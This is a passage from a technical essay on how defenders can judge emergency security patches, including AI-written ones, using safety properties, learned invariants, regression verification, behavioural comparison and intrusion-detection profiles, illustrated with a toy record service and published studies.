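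TrendAI's explanation is that language models tend to apply common, well-documented remedies for a type of flaw, and these can stop one particular attack while leaving the flaw in place. If that is what happened with LiteLLM, the patch would have passed a test that replayed the reported attack. TrendAI recommends treating AI-written patches as proposals, testing them against real attacks, and having someone review them in their technical context.

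A bad patch here could have serious consequences. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* notes that an attacker who compromises such a gateway may also gain access to the credentials and services behind it. TrendAI's decoy systems recorded attackers trying to use the flaw to steal cloud credentials. The incomplete patch was only part of the problem, since 65% of the 4,459 internet-reachable LiteLLM installations that TrendAI examined were running a version older than the patch.

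Broken fixes still make up a small share of the public record. Oren Yomtov of Terra Security examined published vulnerability records and found that the share of open-source fixes later reported as broken rose about eightfold in 2026. ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* reports that the share of fixes needing another fix within 90 days rose from under 0.5% to 2.3%. This is far below P2Patch's 41%, but P2Patch attacked every patch it could, whereas a broken fix enters the public record only if somebody looks for a bypass, finds one and reports it.

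Yomtov also found that fixes for flaws that attackers are known to have exploited are reported broken about four times as often as other fixes from the same vendors. He thinks the likely reason is that more people study them. Attackers study fixes too, and Help Net Security reports Yomtov's warning that a patch which blocks only the reported input shows them where the vulnerable code is and what the defender thought the bug was. An attacker who read the code of countermeasure B would probably try request 13 next.

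## Requiring safety properties that hold whatever the attack

Requests 12 and 13 break the same rule, because both make the record service read memory outside its ten records. The operators could have stated this rule before they saw either request, since programmers have known for decades that a program shouldn't read past the end of an array. They could then require every countermeasure to obey it.

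A general rule also helps a team avoid describing the flaw too narrowly, for example as "the response contains the secret key". The rule "no read outside the ten records" rejects B, because B lets request 13 through, and accepts A, C, D and E.

### Four properties that someone can state in advance

Memory safety requires a program to access memory only within the bounds of an object that still exists. Reading past the end of an array is a spatial violation, and using an object after the program has released it is a temporal one. Memory safety covers a large share of the zero-day exploits seen in real attacks in 2025. *CodeMechanic* (Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Google's Project Zero showing that 25 of the 31 corrupted memory.

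Languages such as Java check every array access while the program runs. For C programs, testers commonly use AddressSanitizer, a tool that places forbidden zones around objects and reports any access to those zones. It can miss an access that skips over a zone and lands in another object. Some attacks involve no invalid memory access, so memory checks don't stop them. For example, attackers could make plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives, write files outside the chosen directory.

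Control-flow integrity requires a program to follow only the paths through its code that its developers intended, which rules out injected code. A monitor can enforce it by checking the destination whenever the program jumps to an address it has computed, and stopping the program if the destination isn't permitted. Request 12 satisfies this property, because the service runs the same instructions for 12 as for 3 and only reads from a different place.

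A program is free of runtime errors if it never divides by zero, follows a null pointer or overflows an integer. Some analysers can prove this for every input without running the program. In *SoK*, a survey of 64 tools for repairing vulnerabilities, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe several that use formal analysis to find the property a flaw violates. They note that real programs are hard to model accurately and can have too many possible states to search. Even a complete proof that Roundcube had no runtime errors wouldn't have prevented the attack on it, because attackers made the mail server contact private machines without causing any operation to fail.

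A conservation property requires some total to stay the same or to change only in known ways. A transfer between two accounts shouldn't change the sum of all balances, and the change in a water tank's volume should equal what flowed in minus what flowed out. A monitor can recompute the sum after every transaction, or compare the level sensor with the flow meters. These checks catch money created from nothing and a falsified sensor that contradicts the others. They don't catch a thief who moves another customer's money into his own account, because the total is unchanged.

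None of these properties depends on what the system is for, so people can state each one once for thousands of programs. That makes it worthwhile to build good tools for checking it. This is a large advantage over the specifications that Dodds finds so hard to get from his clients.

### How ClearView learned invariants and enforced them

Other useful rules are specific to one program, such as "the number is at most 9" for the record service. A tool can guess such rules by watching the program run. Daikon, the best-known tool of this kind, has a set of templates such as "x is at least c" or "x is no larger than y". It keeps the rules that hold in every execution it observes, but these are only likely invariants. If clients requested only records 0 to 8 during the observation, Daikon would infer an upper limit of 8, and enforcing that limit by refusing larger numbers would produce countermeasure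 D.

Perkins, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, built a system called ClearView that uses Daikon to repair running Windows programs without their source code. It works in five steps:

1. ClearView watches normal executions and learns invariants about the values in memory and in the processor's registers. It uses three forms: a value is always one of a known set, a value never falls below a constant, or one value never exceeds another.
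2. Monitors watch for failures. One detects jumps to code that the program shouldn't run, and the other detects writes outside the bounds of a memory block. Either stops the program and reports where the failure occurred.
3. ClearView installs checks on the invariants near that place and waits for the attack to happen twice more. It prefers invariants that the program violated just before each failure and satisfied at all other times.
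4. It generates patches that enforce one of these invariants. A patch may change the offending value, skip a function call or return early from the current function.
5. It applies a patch and watches the result. A patch that runs for ten seconds without a failure or crash counts as a success, but ClearView keeps observing and may replace it later.

ClearView chooses between patches by keeping a score for each one. Every success adds a point, every failure subtracts one, and a patch that has never failed gets a bonus.

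For example, one attack made the Firefox browser compute a negative array position and fetch an object from there, which led it to run the attacker's code. ClearView had learned that the position was never below zero. Its patch changed any negative position to zero, so Firefox fetched a genuine object and kept running. The same coding mistake occurred in three similar procedures, apparently because someone had copied the code. ClearView repaired them one after another, which took twelve presentations of the attack instead of the usual minimum of four.

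### The red-team exercise

In February 2008, DARPA had eleven engineers from the company Sparta attack a small group of machines running Firefox under ClearView's protection. The engineers had ClearView's source code, the invariants it had learned, and its developers' analysis of its weaknesses. They used ten exploits, after confirming that each could run an attacker's code in the unprotected browser.

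ClearView blocked all ten attacks. For seven, it also found a patch that let Firefox survive the attack and display later pages correctly. Finding a successful patch took an average of 4.9 minutes from the first attack, whereas developers at the time took an average of 28 days to produce and distribute a fix. For three of the flaws, the engineers mixed several variants of the exploit, and the same patch stopped them all. They loaded 57 ordinary web pages and found no difference between the patched and unpatched browsers. They also tried to make ClearView apply a patch when there was no attack, but failed.

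The monitors, which enforce general rules and learn nothing, account for the result of ten out of ten. Recovery relied on the learned invariants and worked in seven cases. ClearView later patched two of the other three flaws, one after its developers let it search more of the program and one after they gave it more pages to learn from. The last flaw needed a rule about the sum of several buffer lengths, which none of Daikon's templates could express.

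The learned invariants probably did better in the exercise than they would against a surprise attack, because Perkins and colleagues had trained ClearView on twelve web pages that used features related to known Firefox vulnerabilities. They had also limited the learning to the related parts of the program. Learning about the whole program made pages load more than 300 times more slowly, though many machines can share the work. The monitors made pages take three times as long to load.

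ClearView would not have detected request 12, because its monitors detect out-of-bounds writes, and request 12 only reads. With a suitable monitor, it might have inferred that the requested number never exceeds the number of the last record. Its standard repair would then change 12 to 9 and return record 9, which is countermeasure E with a different record.

### Learning from a public transaction history

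A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold and transfer digital money. Its past transactions are public, so anyone can study how people normally use it. *Demystifying Invariant Effectiveness for Securing Smart Contracts* (2024) presents Trace2Inv, which turns this history into rules that the contract can enforce.

Trace2Inv first reconstructs the tree of function calls in each transaction from the instructions that the blockchain executed. For each call, it records the function, its arguments, what it returned, and how much gas (the measure of computation that users pay for) was left at the start and end. Next, it traces which values influence sensitive operations. Finally, it fills in a catalogue of templates with values from the contract's history. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) describes the results as "require" conditions, which cancel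 any transaction that doesn't meet them.

Suppose nobody has ever withdrawn more than 500 coins at once from a contract. A rule learned from that history might cancel any larger withdrawal. This would stop a thief from taking 10,000 coins at once, even if nobody understood how he had got access to them. It would also cancel an honest customer's first withdrawal of 600 and let a patient thief take 400 at a time. Raising the limit causes fewer false alarms but allows larger thefts. SmartOracle, another tool that *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* describes, may catch some of the patient thieves because it learns rules that span several transactions.

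According to the same paper, learned invariants can't protect a newly deployed contract, because it has no history to learn from. An emergency replacement for an attacked contract would have this problem too.

The tool InvCon+ passes learned invariants through a verifier and keeps only those it can prove. A rule proved for every transaction that the unpatched contract can process raises no false alarms, but it also holds during the attack, so enforcing it can't stop the attack. A learned rule is useful as a guard only if it forbids something the code currently allows, and nobody can prove such a rule from the code alone. Proved rules are still useful for testing a countermeasure, because a patch that breaks one has changed something the old code guaranteed.

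### Deriving a mitigation from the violated property

Zheng and colleagues use a general property to write the countermeasure as well as to check it. Their system, CodeMechanic, starts from an input that crashes a program through a spatial memory violation. An AI model then has to fill in a fixed condition instead of writing whatever patch it likes:

ptr < buf_begin or ptr + sizeof(*ptr) > buf_end.

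Here ptr is the address the program is about to use, sizeof(*ptr) is the number of bytes it will access there, and the other two terms mark the start and end of the memory block. The model must find expressions in the source code for all three addresses. Conventional debugging tools compare these expressions with the addresses in the actual crash. Just before the dangerous access, CodeMechanic then inserts a check that ends the program if the condition is true.

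Zheng and colleagues intend this as a temporary measure while developers prepare a proper repair. In the record service, such a guard would keep the key secret, but anyone could shut the service down by sending request 12. They accept such shutdowns because a program that stops is usually less dangerous than one that runs an attacker's code. They leave out temporal violations because a program usually has no reliable way to tell whether an object still exists.

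Zheng and colleagues tested CodeMechanic and two AI agents that may change any part of a program on 101 real flaws. All three used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash and had up to five attempts per flaw. A patch counted as plausible if the original crash no longer occurred. They then examined every plausible patch by hand.

| System | Plausible patches | Acceptable on inspection | Equivalent to the developers' repair |
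|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMechanic | 51 | 34 | 17 |
| PatchAgent | 36 | 23 | 5 |
| San2Patch | 45 | 17 | 4 |

An acceptable patch prevents the reported access without breaking the program's intended function on expected inputs. CodeMechanic produced the largest number of acceptable patches, for $9.90 in total, compared with $106.39 for San2Patch. But 17 of its 51 plausible patches were wrong, so 67% were acceptable, barely more than PatchAgent's 64%. The restricted format therefore seems to have helped mostly by producing more patches. It also made their behaviour more predictable, since CodeMechanic's guards stop the program, whereas four of PatchAgent's acceptable patches and six of San2Patch's could silently mishandle malformed input.

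The wrong guards show that a correct general property can still be misapplied to a particular program. In one case, the program was about to read position i of a text that began at address s. The model took s + i as the end of the text, so the guard treated every read at that point as a violation and always stopped the program. In another case, the model copied a memory address from the crashing run into the guard. The address may differ in the next run, and the attack may then succeed. The first mistake resembles countermeasure C, and the second resembles B.

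### Repairing the invariant where it first breaks

A guard at the crash site leaves the source of the bad value in place. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* presents Kumushi, an AI system designed to find that source. Kumushi spends up to 12 hours altering the captured input to produce other inputs that crash the program, and records which functions run each time. It combines these records with evidence from the crash report and the source code, ranks the functions, and gives the 20 most suspicious to the model that writes the patch.

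Kumushi and Codex, both using GPT-5.2, tried to patch the same 178 flaws in C and C++ programs. To succeed, a patch had to stop the original crash, pass the project's tests and withstand a further 12-hour search for crashing variants. Kumushi succeeded on 152 flaws and Codex on 153.

Human reviewers who didn't know which system had written each patch found a difference that these tests had not detected. They judged that 84.9% of Kumushi's successful patches repaired the root cause, compared with 77.8% of Codex's, though this gap could be due to chance. When they directly compared patches for the 144 flaws that both systems had patched, they preferred Kumushi's 68 times and Codex's 39 times, and rated the other 37 pairs as equal. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.0065).

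One of these flaws was in libsndfile, a library that reads audio files. Its decoder assumed that the data in each block, after a header of 4 bytes per channel, came in whole groups of 4 × channels bytes. A malformed file could violate this assumption and make the decoder write past the end of its buffer. Codex identified the requirement while examining the code, but its final patch only skipped the writes that would fall outside the buffer. Kumushi's patch rejected the file at the start unless

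(blockalign − 4 × channels) mod (4 × channels) = 0,

where blockalign is the size of a block. Both patches prevent the out-of-bounds write, so a test for memory safety can't distinguish them. With Codex's patch, however, the program continues to decode a file whose stated measurements contradict each other.

Kumushi's method fails when nothing it can observe connects the crash to its cause. In another mruby flaw, the compiler had produced faulty instructions long before the program crashed. Kumushi could not trace the crash back to the compiler, so it put a guard at the crash site. Codex wrote its own tool to display the compiled instructions, found the fault and repaired the compiler. Kumushi cost an average of $4.02 per flaw, compared with $0.86 for Codex, and its 12-hour search is too slow for the first hours of an attack. A team could install a guard first and replace it once someone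 finds the root cause.

### Countermeasures that break no rule

C, D and E satisfy every property discussed so far that applies to the record service, because none of those properties requires the service to answer, let alone answer correctly.

General properties also don't cover authorisation. Suppose each record belongs to a different client, and an attacker asks for record 3, which isn't his. The service reads memory it is allowed to read and returns it to the wrong person. To forbid this, someone has to specify who may see which record, and that depends on the service. The properties' guarantees can also fail if the attacker uses a hardware effect that changes or reveals memory without the program accessing anything out of bounds.

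If a patch is checked only for errors, it can pass by removing the service. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined GenProg, an early automatic repair system that had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects. Some of GenProg's tests checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which usually means that no error occurred. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported patches gave the right output even on the inputs used to test them.

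Of the 110 patches that did give the right output on those inputs, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Some of the deletions removed important safety checks and created new memory overflows. Qi and colleagues built a system that could only delete functionality, and it repaired at least as many defects correctly as GenProg did. Most of these defects didn't involve attacks, but a defender who checks only for the absence of errors faces the same risk.

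### Rinard's case for acceptable behaviour

Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT who co-wrote both the ClearView paper and the re-examination of GenProg, has long argued that software often needs only to behave acceptably, rather than correctly. He calls this approach acceptability-oriented computing. On this view, E may be a good countermeasure.

Qi and colleagues give the main reasons. A browser or server processes many inputs, so if it survives a malicious one, it can still serve everyone else. The right response to the malicious input may not matter, and sometimes nobody knows what it is. Finding out may require repairing the flaw by hand first, which defeats the purpose of an automatic response. An earlier technique, failure-oblivious computing, therefore discards out-of-bounds writes and makes up values for out-of-bounds reads, much as E does.

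Such repairs are also correct more often than one might expect. Qi and colleagues report that one tool that handles null pointers and division by zero made programs behave exactly like the developers' patched versions for most of 18 known vulnerabilities. They also judged at least four of ClearView's nine successful patches to be correct, although ClearView is designed only for survival. The other five let Firefox survive, but nobody has shown that they are correct.

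Rinard's approach and CodeMechanic respond to the same violation in opposite ways. Perkins and colleagues object that stopping the program turns every error into a loss of service, while Zheng and colleagues prefer that loss to continuing in a compromised state. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer can do. Little harm follows if Firefox displays a malicious page oddly, but a faulty billing program that asks for record 12 and receives record 0 may charge the wrong customer, and an error message would have been much safer. Perkins and colleagues accept this limit and recommend survival techniques for systems that can tolerate some variation in their results, such as information retrieval. They consider these techniques less suitable for compilers or long chains of dependent calculations.

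Unlike the general safety properties, Rinard's standard requires the system to keep serving its users. C clearly fails it, and D fails it for anyone who needs record 9. Yet both could pass ClearView's automatic test of running for ten seconds without a failure or crash. The red team ran a more demanding test by comparing ordinary pages in the patched and unpatched browsers.

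## Requiring that legitimate behaviour stay as it was

The red team could compare web pages in the patched and unpatched Firefox without describing what a browser should do, because they took the unpatched browser's display as correct. Any difference would have counted against the patch. The operators of the record service could do the same by sending requests 0 to 9 to the old service and the repaired one. C and D would fail because both refuse record 9.

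The old system is a convenient specification because nobody has to write a new statement of purpose. Anyone can run the system to see what it does with a given input, including inputs that Dodds's clients say they have never thought about. But the old system also contains the flaw, so somebody still has to say which part of its behaviour should change.

### Proving that two versions agree

Regression testing compares the old and new versions of a program on a fixed list of inputs. Regression verification tries to prove that they agree on every input, or on every input outside a stated set. As *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) explains, this means verifying a program against an older version of itself instead of a specification that a user supplies. If V is the old program, V′ the new one and L the set of inputs on which they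 may differ, the claim to prove is

V(x) = V′(x) for every x not in L.

One way to prove this is to write a third program that passes the same input to both versions and asserts that their results are equal, which an ordinary verification tool can check. Functions that call themselves need an extra step, which *Verifying Procedural Programs via Constrained Rewriting Induction* (2014) describes. The prover first replaces the inner calls in both versions with calls to the same unknown function, then compares what remains. Lahiri, who co-wrote DeepDiff, had earlier helped build SymDiff, a symbolic differencing tool that compares what two versions do instead of their text.

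Many such tools prove only partial equivalence, which means that the two versions return the same value whenever both finish on the same input. A countermeasure that hangs on every request never finishes, so it is partially equivalent to any service. Ruling it out requires a separate proof that the new version finishes.

No procedure can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, but two versions of one program usually share most of their code. *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR* (2018) describes tools that consider only the behaviour a change can affect, and another that checks the possible inputs one part at a time. The second approach suits an emergency because even an unfinished run has covered some of the inputs. The paper describes the usual aim as proving equivalence to an already verified old program. Most software has not been verified, so equivalence usually shows only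 that the new version is as right or as wrong as the old one outside L.

### DARPA's Assured Micropatching programme

DARPA wanted guarantees of this kind for vehicles, aircraft and industrial equipment, which stay in service much longer than personal computers. Owners of these systems may have lost the source code, in which case engineers have to change the compiled program, or binary, directly. A micropatch changes as few bytes as possible. According to DARPA's programme description, *AMP*, small changes should make it possible to prove that a patch preserves the system's "original baseline functionality". With such a proof, testing and deployment should take days instead of months.

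The programme assumed that the flaw was known. In DARPA's account, someone has already understood it and repaired it in the current source code, but can't safely get the repair into all the devices in use. Even so, the teams set out to prove different things. Vanderbilt University's *Ironpatch* project aimed to show both that the vulnerability was gone and that the baseline functionality was unchanged. Draper's *How to Deal with Legacy Software Vulnerabilities* describes a tool, VIBES, that proves a patch makes only the intended change, which leaves open whether that change was the right one.

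A second Draper tool, *cozy* (Helbling, Leach-Krouse and colleagues, 2025), can expose a bad patch by comparing the original and patched binaries. It uses symbolic execution, which runs a program on unknown values and records the conditions that lead to each outcome. The tool does this for both binaries, pairs the outcomes that the same input can reach, and displays any differences.

Their example is a small database program that joins a command, a user's role and some data into one string, separated by semicolons. Guests may store data but not delete it. A guest can get around this by entering "DELETE;root" as the command, because the program later splits the string at the semicolons and reads "root" as the role. The first patch rejects any string with more than two semicolons. This stops the attack, but cozy found an input with a semicolon in its data that the old program stored and the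 patched one rejected. The second patch rejects semicolons only in the command, and the comparison found no unwanted changes.

cozy doesn't need a specification to find such differences. But a person had to enter the rule that guests can't delete, and had to know that data may contain semicolons, before the refusal looked like a mistake.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *VERIBIN*, tried to automate more of that judgement. They divide a function's inputs into those it accepts and those it rejects with an error. A patch is "Safe to Apply" if

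1. the patched function accepts no input that the original rejected, and
2. for every input it accepts, it returns the same value, writes the same data outside the function and makes the same calls to other functions.

They chose this definition because security patches often just add a check that rejects bad inputs. They say it doesn't show that the patch closes the hole. It also doesn't show that the newly rejected inputs were bad. The unpatched record service accepts every number, so A, B, C and D all satisfy the definition by accepting fewer. C satisfies it trivially, because it accepts no inputs to compare. E fails because it accepts request 12 but returns something different. The over-strict semicolon patch would also appear to pass, since it only adds refusals.

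The team tried VeriBin on 125 patches and could analyse 86 of them. Most of the other 39 exceeded its time or memory limits. Analysis took about 22 minutes on average, after about 15 minutes of preparation. VeriBin judged 93% of the 86 correctly and never approved a patch that failed the definition.

Only 32 of the 86 patches, or 37%, met the definition strictly. The share rose to 58% when analysts could accept differences they considered harmless, such as an extra call to a logging function. DARPA supplied seven of the 125 patches for the programme's own challenges. VeriBin could analyse six of those seven. None met the definition strictly, and two met it with an analyst's judgement. The definition is demanding, but these figures suggest that real security patches often change more than the set of inputs a program accepts.

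DARPA's *Assured MicroPatching (AMP) Program* (2025) reports that the programme produced micropatches for known vulnerabilities in embedded systems, with proofs that the patches preserve the original functionality, and that these proofs cut testing and deployment from months to days. This is DARPA's assessment of its own programme. The tools may well save a lot of testing, but VeriBin's results show that whether a patch "preserves the original functionality" can depend on what an analyst is willing to overlook.

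### DeepDiff and the 385 patches

Sarker and Lahiri apply the same idea to patches for flaws in C and C++ source code. Their oracle, which detects crashes and memory errors, underlies three definitions:

- A benign input is one that the unpatched program handles without the oracle reporting a failure.
- A witness input is a benign input on which the patched and unpatched programs behave differently.
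- A patch is plausible, relative to a finite set of benign inputs, if it stops the reported crash and none of those inputs is a witness.

A witness proves that behaviour has changed. Finding none proves nothing about inputs outside the tested set.

The faulty OpenSC patch, which rejected every valid name, shows what this adds to the usual tests. Sarker and Lahiri compare three versions of the program:

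| Input or test | Unpatched program | Developers' patch | Faulty patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name that triggers the flaw | Crash | Rejected | Rejected |
| Valid name within bounds | File created | File created | Rejected |
| Existing tests and attack replay | Not applicable | Pass | Pass |

The faulty patch stops the attack only because it rejects every name that converts to a number, including the attacker's. The project's tests never check that a valid name produces a file, so they don't detect the error. Running the old program on one valid name is enough to expose it.

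To measure how often this works, Sarker and Lahiri introduced errors into the developers' patches for 118 flaws in 40 projects by negating conditions, swapping function arguments, replacing return values and shifting limits by one. After discarding the altered patches that no longer stopped the attack, they had 251 wrong patches and 134 right ones. DeepDiff runs the patched and unpatched programs on benign inputs and compares the values that the affected function writes to its variables.

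Running the patched program on those inputs and checking for crashes or build failures exposed 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing its behaviour with the old program's exposed 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches. Roughly 90 of the 251 wrong patches still went undetected.

Much depends on where the benign inputs come from. In the most balanced version, an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, first reads both programs and describes inputs that it suspects they treat differently. An AI agent turns these descriptions into actual inputs, and DeepDiff discards any that make the old program fail. The other versions detected more or fewer wrong patches, with a corresponding change in false alarms:

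| Source of benign inputs | Wrong patches detected | Right patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Alterations of the captured attack, without AI | 10% | 6% |
| AI given the flaw and the surrounding code | 46% | 16% |
| AI's suspicions about the patch under test | 64% | 18% |
| AI's suspicions about all the patches | 71% | 30% |

Sarker and Lahiri also tried flagging patches based on differences the model predicted, without running anything. This detected 79% of the wrong patches and flagged 19% of the right ones, which looks better than any row in the table. But when they ran the inputs derived from those predictions, only about 65% of the usable ones showed a difference, so a developer would have to investigate many predictions without finding a difference. Requiring at least twelve predicted differences removed every false alarm but reduced detection to 16% of the wrong patches.

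These figures probably don't carry over directly to patches that AI agents write. A small error in a good patch differs from a misplaced guard like the one in mruby. Sarker and Lahiri also chose flaws whose repair lies in the same function, whereas the repairs in PatchBench lie further from the crash.

### Why correct patches were flagged

Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to limitations of their comparison, which can, for example, mistake a renamed variable for a change in behaviour. In other cases, the developers had changed the program's behaviour on purpose.

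One such patch repaired another part of OpenSC, where a negative status code meant that an earlier step had failed. The old program ignored negative codes and carried on without crashing, but when the code was zero, it released a piece of memory and then tried to use it. The developers corrected the condition, so the program now releases the memory and reports the error when the code is negative. Inputs that lead to a negative code had never caused a crash, so they count as benign. The patched program treats them differently, so DeepDiff flagged the patch, even though the old program had been wrong to ignore the error.

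In a second case, the developers fixed a subtraction that could produce a huge number and added another limit to the same loop. That limit also affected inputs that had never caused a crash.

Sarker and Lahiri consider false alarms less serious than missed errors, because a developer receives the witness input and can decide whether the change was intentional. This is reasonable when the developer has time to look. During an attack, however, a false alarm can delay a correct patch while the flaw remains open, and the person judging the witness may not yet understand the flaw.

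### How the oracle decides which behaviour to keep

The choice of oracle can matter more than the choice of inputs. Suppose the operators of the record service count only crashes as failures. Request 12 doesn't crash the service, but they know it is the attack, so they exclude it by hand. Every other number then counts as benign, including 13, which returns a piece of memory from outside the records. A strict comparison requires the repaired service to keep returning that memory. Of the five countermeasures, only B passes. A, the correct one, fails because it answers 13 with an error.

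If the operators use a memory checker instead, it raises an alarm for 10 and every higher number, so the benign inputs are now 0 to 9. A, B and E pass because they return the right record for each of these inputs, while C and D fail because they refuse record 9.

Neither comparison is enough to select A, but the memory checker's version works well alongside two other requirements:

| Requirement | A | B | C | D | E |
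|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same response wherever the old service didn't crash, except for 12 | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Same response wherever the memory checker raised no alarm | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No read outside the ten records for any request | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| No change except new refusals (VeriBin's definition) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

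Only A passes the last three. The operators needed to know very little about the service to get this far, but they made two decisions about it. They chose the memory checker, which meant treating reads outside the records as the mistake, and they allowed only new refusals, which meant that a request the service can't properly fulfil should get an error. The second decision would have ruled out ClearView's repair of Firefox, which let the browser carry on with a corrected value.

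The first decision works only because the flaw involves memory. If the attacker requested another client's record instead, no memory checker would raise an alarm. The request would count as benign, and the comparison would require the service to keep returning the record unless somebody gave the oracle a list of which client owns which record. That list is part of the specification the operators hoped to do without. Sarker and Lahiri acknowledge that, for this reason, their results may not extend to authorisation flaws.

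A comparison depends on its oracle as heavily as Brumley and colleagues' filters depend on their vulnerability condition, which has the same role.

### Learning normal behaviour from system calls

Another approach is to learn from observation which behaviour is normal, without deciding for each input what counts as a failure. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) did this to detect intrusions by recording system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. They took inspiration from the immune system, which can attack foreign material it has never encountered before.

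Their profile lists which calls follow which others within a short distance. Suppose a normal run consists of the calls

open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close

and the profile looks three places ahead. It records, for example, that "mmap" came one and two places after "read", and "open" came three places after it. If a later run has "open" in place of the fourth call, then "open" comes two places after "read", which never happened before. This one substitution creates four such mismatches. For a run of L calls and a profile that looks k places ahead, the largest possible number is

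k(L − (k + 1)/2).

With L = 8 and k = 3 this gives 18, so the run has a mismatch rate of 4/18, or 22%.

The researchers profiled the mail program sendmail with 112 test messages. These produced over 1.5 million system calls, but the profile needed only about 1,500 entries because the program's behaviour was regular. With the longest window they used, eleven calls, two successful attacks on sendmail gave mismatch rates between 1.7% and 5.3%, but a third gave only 0.3%. A forwarding loop, in which two accounts kept sending each other the same message, gave 2.3%. The loop can slow a machine down but isn't an attack. Any threshold low enough to catch all three attacks would have flagged the loop too.

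Forrest and colleagues expected to miss attacks in which the program makes only its usual calls, such as when an intruder uses someone else's account. A profile also describes only one version of a program in one configuration. If a correct patch adds a new sequence of calls, that sequence will count as an anomaly under the old profile, so a defender can't simply use the profile to approve patches.

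### Attacks that look normal

An attacker who knows the profile can design an attack to fit it. Wagner and Soto call this a mimicry attack in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (2002). They studied pH, a descendant of the 1996 system that also slows a program down when it behaves abnormally.

They represented every sequence of system calls pH would accept as one finite-state machine, and all the variants of an attack they considered as another. They could then search for a sequence that both machines accept. Variants could include harmless extra calls, since nearly any system call can be made to have no useful effect. The profile also didn't include the arguments of calls, so pH couldn't distinguish opening an ordinary library file from opening the password file.

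Wagner and Soto started with an existing attack on a file-transfer server, which pH detected. Their first search found no version that pH would miss, because the attack used three calls that never appeared in normal operation. They then substituted an attack that did similar harm without those calls, and the search found a sequence with no mismatches. Finding it took a few hours once the software was ready.

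They checked the sequence against the learned profile with a stricter detector, but didn't build it into a working attack or run it against a protected machine. They tested one attack, one server and one detector, and warned that this shows a risk exists but not how large it is. They recommended that detectors also examine the arguments of calls and keep the profile as small and precise as possible.

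Chlipala's argument that almost any specification rules out a takeover applies only when the program has been proved to meet the specification. It doesn't cover a profile checked by a monitor, even though the profile forbids some behaviour. A monitor only observes what the program actually does, so an attacker who has taken control can avoid everything the profile forbids.

### When the old behaviour is the wrong standard

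A profile of normal behaviour is useful only if it was recorded while the system was healthy. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour from both deliberate test runs and live use. Live use shows what people do with a program, but it also includes anything an attacker does during the recording. For this reason, Wagner and Soto disconnected their test machine from the network and made sure that pH hadn't learned their attack as normal.

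The record service's operators can't be sure of this on the first morning. If someone had been sending request 12 every night for a month, a profile built from the logs would include the key as a normal response, and A would look like the anomaly.

The same problem affects comparison with an old binary. Wu and colleagues show that VeriBin can detect the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression package whose build process attackers altered to insert malicious code. The comparison works because they have a clean version. If defenders' only old version already contains the backdoor, the tool will report its removal as a change in behaviour. They need a copy from before the compromise, which they also need for a rollback.

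Sometimes an attack uses a feature exactly as its designers built it. The sendmail attack with a mismatch rate of only 0.3% did this. Older installations had a mail address called "decode", which unpacked any file sent to it and wrote the file wherever the sender specified, if the permissions there allowed it. Removing the address stops the attack but also stops legitimate use. No countermeasure can keep the whole feature and stop the attack, so somebody has to state which behaviour should change, perhaps with the help of AI.

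Emergencies can also justify giving up legitimate behaviour. If the engineers need an hour to write A, they might install C, which refuses every request, in the meantime. C fails the comparison on all ten legitimate requests, but it keeps the key secret for that hour. The comparison gives the same result whether clients can wait, in which case C may be the best choice, or a hospital needs record 3 immediately, in which case C may be a terrible one.

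## Requiring that the countermeasure do no harm

A team could require directly that a countermeasure do no harm, instead of comparing it with the old system. This requirement seems well suited to a new attack because it concerns the response, so the team can state it without understanding the attacker. But researchers have defined "harm" formally in several ways, and whether even an ordinary countermeasure counts as harmful can depend on the definition used.

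### Changes that nobody listed

On the simplest view, harm is any change outside an agreed list. A frame condition names the things an operation may change and requires everything else to stay the same. If M is the list, s the state beforehand and s′ the state afterwards, the condition is

s′(v) = s(v) for every v not in M.

Programmers need such conditions even when nobody is attacking. Suppose a specification of a bank transfer gives only the new balances of the two accounts involved. A program that also emptied a third account would still meet the specification. The verification language Dafny has a "modifies" clause to prevent this, and its verifier rejects code that changes existing data not listed in the clause.

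A frame condition for a countermeasure is quick to write. For example, the team might allow changes to one firewall table and forbid changes to any other file on the machine. But the condition permits any change to that table, and a small change can do enormous damage. In July 2024, a routine data file from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers.

In the record service, all five candidates leave the ten records and the key unchanged, so they satisfy a frame condition on stored data, even one with an empty list. C and D fail only if somebody decides that refusing a valid request also counts as harm.

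### Behaviour that already obeys the policy

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that correct a program while it runs. Their monitor sees each action the program is about to take and can let it through, suppress it or insert another. Let σ be the sequence of actions the program attempts, M(σ) the sequence that gets past the monitor, and P the policy. They ask for two things:

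- Soundness: M(σ) obeys P for every σ.
- Transparency: if σ already obeys P, then M(σ) is equivalent to σ.

Transparency resembles what regression verification is used to prove, except that the policy determines where the old and new behaviour may differ. Suppose the policy is that no response contains memory from outside the ten records. Responses to requests 0 to 9 already obey it, so C and D aren't transparent. B is transparent but unsound, because request 13 still leaks memory. A and E are both transparent and sound, since a monitor may replace a forbidden response with anything the policy allows, including record 0.

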